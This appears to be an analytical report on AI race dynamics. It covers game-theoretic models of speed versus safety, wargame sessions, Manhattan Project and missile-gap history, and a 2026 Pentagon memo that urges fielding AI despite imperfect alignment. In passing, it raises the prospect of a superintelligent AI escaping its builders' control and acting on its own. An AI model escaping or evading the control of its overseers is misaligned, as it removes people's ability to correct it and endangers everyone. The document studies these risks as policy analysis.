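A government has to decide how fast to develop AI long before anyone knows whether AGI would give it a decisive advantage. Leaders who expect the winner to dominate everyone else have more reason to accept dangers they would otherwise avoid. Several groups of researchers have tried to work out how much more risk such leaders would accept, using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

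### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced a model that later ones build on, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as planned. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster, however careful the other teams were.

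A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". At zero enmity it doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at an enmity of 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The table applies their formulas to a case in which skill ranges from 0 to 1, so a team that drops every precaution can make up for even the largest difference in skill.

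| Chance of disaster | No team knows anyone's skill, even its own | Each team knows only its own skill | Every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams makes disaster more likely here because a team's recklessness matters only if that team wins, and each team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. The effect can reverse when skill matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner among many teams is then probably skilled enough not to need shortcuts.

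Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row of the table. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half enmity. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's laboratories publish benchmark scores and can see roughly how far apart they are.

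Enmity is the closest thing in the model to belief in a decisive advantage, because it measures how bad it would be for someone else to win. A government that expects to live tolerably under another country's lead has low enmity, even towards a country it dislikes. If it expects permanent subjugation, its enmity is close to 1, and it takes more risks with the same technology. The match isn't perfect, because a government could believe in a decisive advantage and still trust the ally about to gain one.

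### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two states that choose at the same time whether to develop AGI cautiously or to develop it faster with less effort to reduce risk. In the model, exactly one state builds AGI and gets a benefit A. The other gets a smaller benefit B from using the technology once it exists.

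If both states choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious state still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either state accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, which represents the danger of misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

If a state expects its rival to be cautious, accelerating raises its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but the state loses c. If the gain is worth more than c, accelerating is the state's best choice whatever the rival does. Both states then accelerate and end up worse off than if both had been cautious, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, mutual caution is also stable, because neither state would gain by abandoning it alone.

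The table gives one state's payoffs when x is 0.3.

| This state | Its rival | A = 60, B = 40, c = 10 | A = 100, B = 5, c = 10 | A = 100, B = 5, c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 50 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Accelerates | Cautious | 44 | 61.5 | 46.5 |
| Cautious | Accelerates | 36 | 23.5 | 8.5 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 40 | 42.5 | 27.5 |

When A is 60 and B is 40, (0.5 − x)(A − B) is 4, which is less than the danger of 10, so both states can stay cautious. When A is 100 and B is 5, it is 19, so both accelerate. The danger is still 10, and the total benefit, A + B, has risen only from 100 to 105. The main change is in how the leaders expect the winner and loser to divide that benefit. When both states accelerate, each gets 42.5 instead of 52.5, and neither is more likely to win, because their efforts cancel out. If the leaders come to see the danger as 25, both states can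 stay cautious again.

Restraint holds only if each state expects it of the other. If one state is going to accelerate, both will incur c anyway, so the other may as well accelerate too and even the odds. Doing so gives it 40 rather than 36 when A is 60 and B is 40, and 27.5 rather than 8.5 in the most dangerous case.

Under these payoffs, a state also does better by being cautious only if it thinks its rival will be cautious too with a probability above (0.5 − x)(A − B) divided by c. This threshold is 40 percent when A is 60 and B is 40, but 76 percent when A is 100, B is 5 and c is 25. Leaders who believe in a decisive advantage therefore need much more confidence that their rival will be cautious, even when they fear a disaster enough to make restraint possible.

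The belief drives states to race only if leaders also think that haste helps. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that hurried development might cause accidents and a public backlash that slows it down. If x were 0.45, accelerating would hardly improve a state's chances, and even with A at 100 and B at 5, the gain would be only 4.75. States could then remain cautious if accelerating also carried a loss of 10.

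### When the choice repeats

Governments can change their pace from year to year, so Abraham and colleagues also model a series of rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, in which case the states earn smaller returns from ordinary AI. Each state earns C if both are cautious, D if both accelerate, and F if it alone accelerates.

If each state chooses one pace and keeps it until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable when (p/(1 − p)) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) is less than C − F, where p is the chance that AGI arrives in each round. With A at 100, B at 5, c at 10 and x at 0.3, the second factor is 9. C must then exceed F by more than 1 if p is 10 percent, and by more than 9 if p is 50 percent. A government that thinks AGI is close therefore has less reason to wait, since it expects fewer rounds of ordinary returns. It isn't obvious why C would exceed F, because a state that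 develops AI faster than its rival would normally earn more in the meantime.

The threat of retaliation may work better. Suppose each state promises to stay cautious until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. With the same numbers and no ordinary returns, breaking the promise benefits a state only if AGI has more than about a 53 percent chance of arriving in that round. Otherwise the state probably gains a brief lead and then faces a long, dangerous race.

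A round here lasts as long as a rival takes to notice cheating and respond. A state that could discover an accelerated programme within a month would have much less to fear from cheating than one that needed two years. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise ways for states to verify what others are doing. Cooperation also requires that the states not know which round will be the last. If they knew, neither would fear retaliation for cheating in that round. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would then cheat in it, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

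### One believer may be enough

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same benefits and dangers. Suppose instead that one government thinks A is 60 and B is 40, while the other believes in a decisive advantage and thinks A is 100 and B is 5. Both put c at 10. The believer accelerates whatever the other government does. If the sceptic knows this, it accelerates too, because accelerating gives it 40 and holding back gives it 36.

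The sceptical government might also be wrong about its rival. It accelerates as soon as it thinks the rival is less than 40 percent likely to be cautious. Two governments that both doubt the claim could therefore race because each thinks the other believes it.

The two governments may also disagree about the harm. A government that trusted its own engineers and put c at only 3 would accelerate even with A at 60 and B at 40. Abraham and colleagues also assume that one hasty state causes the full danger and a second adds nothing. If the second raised the harm from 10 to 15, the sceptic would stay cautious even against an accelerating rival, because it would gain 4 and lose 5 by accelerating. The believer would still accelerate, because it would gain 19. The conclusion that a state should always match a rival's haste depends partly on an assumption that could easily be false.

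*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for unequal rivals and for disasters much worse than defeat. A safe victory is worth 1 to a state and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. Every state loses C in a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes every precaution, while a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

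For two equal states that have a fairly clear idea of what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give the following thresholds.

| Winner's advantage | C needed for a mutual pause to be stable | C needed for a state to pause while its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1 (winner takes all) | 1.6 | 8.9 |

A government that thinks the winner takes everything must consider a catastrophe about twice as bad, relative to the value of winning, before it will keep to a mutual pause. This threshold falls if states are less sure that superintelligence is possible, because sprinting is then less likely to decide who wins.

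A weaker state is harder to restrain. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten at equal speed, and the winner takes everything. If the weaker state races while the leader pauses, it raises its chance of winning from 10 percent to 33 percent. It will race unless C is at least 3.7. If C were 2, the leader would pause whatever the weaker state did, and the weaker state would race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

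They present their results as support for a moratorium, but their formulas model careful development rather than a ban, because one of the pausing states still builds superintelligence, only safely. They also argue that fear of losing control is growing, which would make restraint easier. They cite, among other evidence, a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. The public may well be more worried, but the Trump administration's 2025 Action Plan, with its talk of global dominance, suggests that American policy has moved away from restraint.

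All of these models end when one side builds AGI. If the loser can build its own a few months later, and the winner can't use those months to stop it, winning is worth only a little more than losing and neither state has much reason to hurry. The evidence on copying and on nuclear deterrence suggests that the gap between winning and losing is smaller than believers think, but governments will act on their own estimates of it.

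### Whether racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that governments understand this and care above all about survival. The case for racing depends on both assumptions, but the paper argues that they also make a race extremely dangerous.

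They argue first that a race could lead to war. A rival that understood the stakes would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack to stop it. If the rival had not yet noticed how important superintelligence was, the United States would be safe, but it would also have nobody to race against. The United States could try to hide the project, but the electricity use, supply chains and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. The rival might also hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be very close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that was supposed to give it time for safety.

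Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed opponent from doing something that looks harmless, though they think war would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that an AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would, if it escaped control, threaten the state that built it as much as its rivals. If the assumption is right, such an escape is more likely. AI would have to improve very quickly to give one state a decisive advantage, because otherwise rivals would keep up, and quick improvement would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

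Finally, they argue that winning could destroy the democracy the Americans were racing to protect. Whoever controlled the AI, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its enemies. That would make a coup far easier and leave democracy dependent on the goodwill of a few people.

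They conclude from these dangers that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that was sure its rival would hold back would hold back too, because 10 is better than 2. It would race only if it feared that its rival was racing, and governments could reduce that fear by verifying an agreement.

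In the RAND model, Katzke and Futerman's argument implies that a decisive advantage would raise both A − B and c. With A at 100 and B at 5, c only has to exceed 19 for caution to be possible. Leaders who take the power of superintelligence seriously, but not its danger, count the increase in A − B but not in c. Kuiken's preference for an American AGI over a Chinese one, for example, makes sense only if the government that builds AGI is likely to control it.

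Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but their conclusion depends on it more than they suggest. In one of their examples, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent would change their decision. But leaders who put their own risk at 1 percent would need an agreement that cut that chance below 1 percent, which would require almost perfect verification. They could accept both of Katzke and Futerman's assumptions and still want to race.

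The argument also depends on the assumption that states care above all about survival. A government that also wanted the winner's wealth and influence might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, and would then be back in a prisoner's dilemma. So the argument is strongest against people who want to race purely for security, as many American advocates of racing say they do.

### The case for moving faster

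The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the Kreps et al. volume, argues that a faster race could be safer. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when governments can't tell how capable their rivals' AI is or how those rivals intend to use it. States that can't tell tend to assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. If development were quick, and governments could follow it through published test results and the amount of computing power in use, they would spend less time in this uncertainty.

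Kreps also expects AGI to help. A government could use it to simulate a crisis before acting, for instance to estimate whether a blockade would lead its opponent to escalate. If rivals used simulations with common standards, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move.

Her argument combines speed with visibility, but the case for visibility is much stronger. In the repeated RAND model, states that can see each other's programmes can punish cheating and so sustain restraint, whatever their pace. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that close and hostile rivals can be more dangerous when they know each other's progress. Visibility may also be hard to achieve. Kreps admits that transparency is itself a prisoner's dilemma, in which China, for example, might keep its work secret to gain a first-mover advantage. A state that expected a decisive advantage would have even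 more reason to keep its work secret.

Moving faster would shorten the uncertain period, but it would also leave less time for testing. Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, whereas Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade. If those people are right, the uncertain period will be short even if no one hurries.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, gives evidence that competition already makes AI companies less cautious. He wrote in 2025 that they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written into their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage accepts that better procedures partly explain the faster testing. His evidence concerns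 companies competing for customers, so it supports the general idea that rivals trade safety for speed, but not the claim that belief in a decisive advantage makes states do it.

### What players do in simulated races

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game that simulates an AI race, between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses policies and divides its researchers among possible advances, and it can keep either decision secret. A dice roll usually helps to decide whether the most advanced AI is safe.

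Most games had 8 to 12 players, and the players were not typical of the public. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences for effective altruists, who tend to worry about AI risk.

In the games, companies almost always began to race when all research was public, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it little priority themselves. Governments competed through their countries' companies in most games and directly in a large minority. Players often made agreements under pressure late in the game, then secretly broke them. The losing side frequently used military force to stop the winner from using its AI, and Katzke and Futerman cite this as evidence for their fear of war. However, several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, so the games aren't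 evidence that a race must have a single winner.

The results are suggestive at best. They come from the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper, and who filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They designed the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Players who worried about AI still cut corners, but the game may have encouraged them to, and losing control of an imaginary AI did them no harm. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't compare players who expected a decisive advantage with players who did not, so the games can't show how much of the racing came from that belief.

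After running these games, the facilitators worried more about military conflict and concluded that a good outcome often requires an agreement that each state will keep its autonomy, whoever builds the most powerful AI first. In the RAND model, such an agreement would raise B, the value of coming second, and so reduce the temptation to accelerate. But if the winner gained a decisive advantage, nobody could force it to honor the agreement.

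## What the atomic bomb and the missile gap show

During the Second World War, American leaders feared that Germany was about to gain a decisive weapon, the atomic bomb. In the late 1950s, they feared that the Soviet Union was about to gain another, a large force of missiles. Both fears were mistaken, but each led the United States to build the weapon itself. Between the two episodes, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, the closest any state has come to the monopoly that some people expect from AGI.

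### The race against a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, which showed that an atomic bomb might be possible. The following April, the German chemist Paul Harteck told his country's War Office that such a bomb would give the first country to use it an "unsurpassable advantage". According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, the War Office then backed research on uranium, months before President Roosevelt read Albert Einstein's letter warning him about atomic weapons.

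Refugee physicists in America, such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, had good reason to fear that they were behind Germany. By the end of 1940 Germany had captured a large supply of uranium in Belgium and the world's largest heavy-water plant, in Norway. Werner Heisenberg's experiments in Berlin that October were comparable to Fermi's at Columbia University.

Germany then fell behind, partly through bad luck. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe miscalculated and ruled out graphite as a material for reactors. Szilard had persuaded American scientists to stop publishing their results, so the Germans could not learn of the mistake from journals. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl recount in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). His advisers expected a bomb to take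 three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. That same month, Roosevelt approved building full-scale American plants. Japanese experts concluded in early 1943 that the United States was probably trying to build a bomb but that Japan might need ten years or more to build one, and their government did little further work.

Harteck's letter shows that the belief in a decisive weapon had reached Berlin as well as Washington. The belief did not make Germany race, because the people in charge did not expect the weapon to be ready in time. It seems to drive a race only when leaders also think they or their enemy can get the weapon soon.

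The Americans knew very little about the German decision. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later said that until he had proof to the contrary, he had to assume that Germany's best scientists had the full support of their government and industry. The Nuclear Museum quotes him as saying that "any other assumption would have been unsound and dangerous." In late November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to look for German atomic research, found strong evidence in Strasbourg that the Germans had not got beyond research and development. The last fears of a German bomb ended in April 1945, when Alsos captured most of Germany's uranium. The Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, as Fermi had in December 1942.

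The discovery in Strasbourg didn't stop the American project. By then the government had built enormous factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and it was still fighting Japan. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of that year because Germany no longer posed a threat, but very few of his colleagues followed him. Fear of a German bomb explains why the project began, but Germany had surrendered by the first test in July 1945.

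Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right in 1942 to push for a bomb, given what they knew. But they argue that better intelligence could have saved vast resources (the project took 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944) and delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons. It might have delayed the Soviet bomb too, since Soviet spies would have had much less to steal.

### Four years of monopoly

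The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested its first on August 29, 1949. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) shows that the United States had few of them during that time. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher totals, perhaps because the two counts cover different things or were taken in different months.

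| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Weapons (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

In the spring of 1947 the arsenal probably did not contain one fully assembled bomb. By the Department's count, the weapons of 1949 had a combined yield of about 4 megatons. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, estimated in a 1967 speech on "mutual deterrence" that 400 weapons of about a megaton each could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Small bombs do more damage per megaton than large ones, but the 1949 arsenal still fell far short of McNamara's standard.

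Hardly anyone knew this at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. So most Americans who argued about what to do with the monopoly did not know how strong it was.

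How much the United States gained from having the bomb first is unclear. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much, because the Soviet Union entered that war in the same week. The American monopoly on the bomb may also have made Stalin more cautious in Europe. When Soviet forces cut the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948, they did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city. But the monopoly did not stop Stalin from starting the blockade, which lasted almost a year, or from tightening his control over Eastern Europe. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs, and cargo planes defeated the blockade. The monopoly also did not persuade the Soviet Union to accept a 1946 American plan to put atomic materials and plants under an international authority.

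Some Americans wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy the capacity to make atomic weapons of any country that was not a firm ally. In May 1949 a military committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities and concluded that it might kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender, and it thought Soviet troops could still advance quickly into Western Europe.

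NSC 68, a strategy review that officials wrote for Truman in April 1950, rejected preventive war for similar military reasons and because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. That September, the head of the Air War College told a reporter he could destroy Russia's atomic bases within a week, and the Air Force suspended him. Moral objections and military weakness both discouraged an attack, so we can't tell from this episode whether American leaders would have held back if they had expected an easy victory.

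American officials and scientists also overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Houghton, a historian of atomic intelligence, writes that they had thought 1953 the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one almost four years before that. By the time the United States had enough weapons to devastate the Soviet Union, it no longer had a monopoly. Its arsenal passed 1,000 weapons in 1953.

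### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. American strategists feared that the Soviet Union would soon have a decisive advantage, because its missiles would be able to destroy American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. Most officials expected this advantage to be temporary. The Gaither committee, a government panel, thought the danger would be greatest around 1961, and the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) notes that intelligence analysts expected new, hardened American missile bases to end the vulnerability soon afterwards.

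The table compares forecasts of the Soviet force in mid-1961 with later findings. The separate 1960 forecasts come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), which an official prepared as the CIA began to revise its view.

| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet ICBMs around mid-1961 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Joint intelligence estimate | As many as 500 |
| February 1960 | Joint intelligence estimate | 140 to 200 |
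| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| September 1961 | Joint intelligence estimate | 10 to 25 |
| Later evidence | Historians | 4 |

The United States had about forty ICBMs at the time, so the gap was ten to one in its favour. In the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's forum *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan traced the figure of 500 to an earlier scare. In 1956 analysts had predicted 500 Soviet bombers by 1961, partly because Soviet pilots had repeatedly flown the same few aircraft past foreign observers at an air show. When CIA economists showed that Soviet factories could not be making so many bombers, people who expected a Soviet attack assumed the factories were making missiles instead and kept the figure of 500.

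Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, but it had actually chosen to build only a few of its clumsy first model and wait for better ones. Tim Naftali, a historian who has studied the Soviet records, says Khrushchev was bluffing because he feared the Americans would exploit his weakness. The bluff worked partly because some Americans wanted to believe it. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the highest estimates came from the Air Force, which stood to gain the most money from a large Soviet threat. Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, used the gap to attack President Eisenhower, who could not rebut them fully without revealing his secret spy planes.

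The analysts' reasoning contributed to the missile gap error, along with interest and deception. The CIA history records that they refused to treat the lack of firm evidence of missile sites as evidence that there were none. This was reasonable while they could see only a small part of a huge and secretive country, but it left them with no way to discover that they were wrong. Kaplan recalled that Air Force officers would show a photograph of a medieval tower in Siberia and suggest that it might contain an ICBM. Kuiken's advice to assume that China could be further ahead in AI than anyone knows has the same weakness.

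Satellites settled the matter in 1961 by photographing most of the places where missiles could have been. But the American government had already started to respond after Sputnik, beginning or accelerating about a dozen strategic weapons programmes by Bird and Bird's count. Kennedy took office in January 1961 and proposed raising production of Polaris missile submarines from five a year to ten. According to Time, this would put 29 of them in the water by 1964 instead of 1967.

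Kaplan says that by around March 1961 senior officials understood that the Soviet Union was behind, yet they kept buying missiles. That autumn the Air Force asked for 600 Minuteman missiles in fixed silos in the next year's budget, and McNamara recommended 100 in a draft memorandum to Kennedy. By 1967 there were 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines. Naftali reports that Kennedy asked McNamara why they had to buy so many when the Soviets had so few. The answer was that nobody wanted to take the political blame if the Soviets started a large programme and were ahead four years later. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, McNamara said publicly in 1967 that the missiles had been insurance against a build-up that the Soviets were capable of but might never have begun.

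Belief in a missile gap was not the only cause of the build-up. Work on the Atlas and Polaris missiles began before Sputnik, and *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) describes rivalry between the armed services as one of the main causes of the arms race. General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles and would probably have wanted them even if no one had believed in the gap. The false belief most likely made the build-up faster and larger, and made it politically difficult to stop once the facts were known.

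Superiority didn't bring dominance this time either. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was well ahead. According to Naftali, this frightened Khrushchev into putting more pressure on the Americans around the world, which ended in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States got the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, but only after Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. An estimate in the State Department archives put the Soviet force at 105 to 120 operational ICBM launchers by October 1963. Norris argues that Americans believed for decades that technical superiority would make them secure, but that the Soviet Union eventually matched every advance before the United States could benefit from its lead.

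### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments owned the atomic bomb from the uranium to the finished weapon, so Hitler could end Germany's chances of building one with a single decision, and Truman could have halted American production. Private companies develop the most advanced AI and sell it to customers. They would still have good reasons to build better models if the American and Chinese governments both stopped believing in a decisive advantage. Whether advanced AI gets built therefore depends less on belief in a race than the atomic bomb did in 1942.

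Commercial use also lets rivals test the AI models that companies sell, whereas a Soviet analyst could not buy an American warhead and test it. Models that companies keep to themselves are much harder to assess. A satellite can count missile silos, but it cannot show how capable the AI in a data centre is. Belfield and Ruhl quote the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and that its rivals might then spend heavily trying to match abilities that nobody has. A mistaken "AI gap" could therefore last longer than the missile gap, which took four years and a new kind of satellite to dispel.

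In 2022, Belfield and Ruhl reassured readers that the United States and its allies still dominated in advanced chips, talent and leading research. The lead in chips remains large, but Chinese models now trail American ones by only months. Belfield and Ruhl's warning about false alarms therefore holds up better today than their evidence that the United States was comfortably ahead.

The American lead of 1945 also didn't compound, because a bomb could not help design the next one and each weapon required scarce uranium or plutonium from enormous factories. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead could grow without anyone building more factories, at least for a time. A finished model is also easy to copy onto whatever chips are available, so the first state to build AGI might have millions of copies at work within weeks, whereas the United States had nine bombs after a year. These differences are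 the best reason to doubt that the atomic monopoly shows how much advantage an AI monopoly would give. AI might also act on its own, a danger Truman never faced with stored bombs.

### The best case for a new Manhattan Project

Defenders of the comparison can accept that Germany was not close to a bomb. Leaders in 1942 had to act on what they knew, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been far worse than an unnecessary expense. Germany's failure was also partly luck. The Department of Energy says that the outcome was far from certain in the early years, and that German industry went on to produce the first jet fighters and ballistic missiles used in war. If its scientists had measured graphite correctly and its government had been more determined, Germany might have come much closer to building a bomb.

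Defenders can add that intelligence agencies underestimate rivals as well as overestimate them. In 1960, American analysts credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of missiles it did not have, but a decade earlier their colleagues had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb four years later than it came. The Manhattan Project also achieved its aim, turning an uncertain idea into a weapon in about three years. The bomb failed to bring dominance partly because the United States had so few and Truman was reluctant to use them. A state with less restraint and a faster-growing weapon might have gained much more from the same four-year monopoly, which is an argument for making sure that such a state does not come first.

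This argument justifies the decision of 1942, but it is weaker as a case for a similar programme against China. The United States was already at war with Germany, so an American project could hardly make Germany more hostile. Starting one in peacetime could give China a new reason to race. In 1942, acting on a false alarm mainly risked wasting money and manpower, whereas a hurried AGI project could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

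The argument also applies only to the decision to start. Work on the bomb continued after Strasbourg, even though the original reason for it was gone, and the Minuteman programme likewise continued after belief in the missile gap had ended. People who want a new Manhattan Project would need to explain what evidence about China would persuade the government to slow down, and who would have the power to make it do so.

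## Pressure to field military AI before it is trusted

States in the models of speed and safety accept more danger in order to finish first. The American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave a similar instruction on January 9, 2026, in an AI strategy memorandum of the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. He told senior officials and commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

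Hegseth did not define "alignment." AI researchers use the word for how closely a system acts as its designers and users intend, but officials also use it for agreement among offices. He may have meant either, since the sentence comes in a paragraph about how quickly the department adopts AI. The ambiguity matters less because he also told officials, on the same page, to remove obstacles in testing and certification.

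### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth expects AI to change the character of warfare within a decade. He thinks the United States starts with an advantage because it has the best AI companies, the most computing power and two decades of data from its own military operations. But he considers the advantage worthless until the armed forces use it. He concludes that "speed wins", and that officials should weigh risks as if the country were already at war.

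He gives no estimate of the risk of delay or the risk of failure. His seven priority projects range from office software to weapons, and he applies the same rule to all of them.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks |
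| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations of war against opponents that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Changing pressure on opponents replaces fixed deployments as a way to deter them |
| GenAI.mil | Three million soldiers and civilian staff get commercial AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take over routine office processes |

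There is no obvious reason why GenAI.mil and Agent Network should accept the same amount of risk, since a bad recommendation from Agent Network could kill people, while a bad answer from GenAI.mil might waste a few hours of a clerk's time.

Each project had six months to give a first demonstration. Every military service, command and agency had 30 days to name at least three projects to follow these. Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models.

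He then listed the "blockers" that officials should eliminate, including rules on data sharing, contracting and hiring, but also test and evaluation, certification, and "authorizations to operate", the formal permission to run software on a military network. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not in a statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which Hegseth named test and evaluation among the barriers and said, "we are blowing up these barriers."

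The board cannot waive every requirement. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, the former Army aviation officer Jake Steckler points to a statute that requires field tests of weapons and munitions under realistic combat conditions. Many of the other requirements are the department's own policy, which its leaders can change without asking Congress.

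### Testing

A month is little time to learn how a new model fails. The armed forces used to test a system once and then use it for years. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) explains why this no longer works. It suited narrow AI that did one task and stayed the same, but a generative model does many tasks and its makers keep changing it. On HalluLens, leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, so current models may do much better, but someone still has to check each one on the tasks that soldiers will give it.

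Kane and Chaudhry also argue that fielding a model hastily can defeat the purpose, because soldiers who don't know when it fails may stop using it. Trusting a model too much is at least as dangerous. People tend to defer to machines that sound confident (automation bias), and a list of targets with exact coordinates looks authoritative even when it is wrong.

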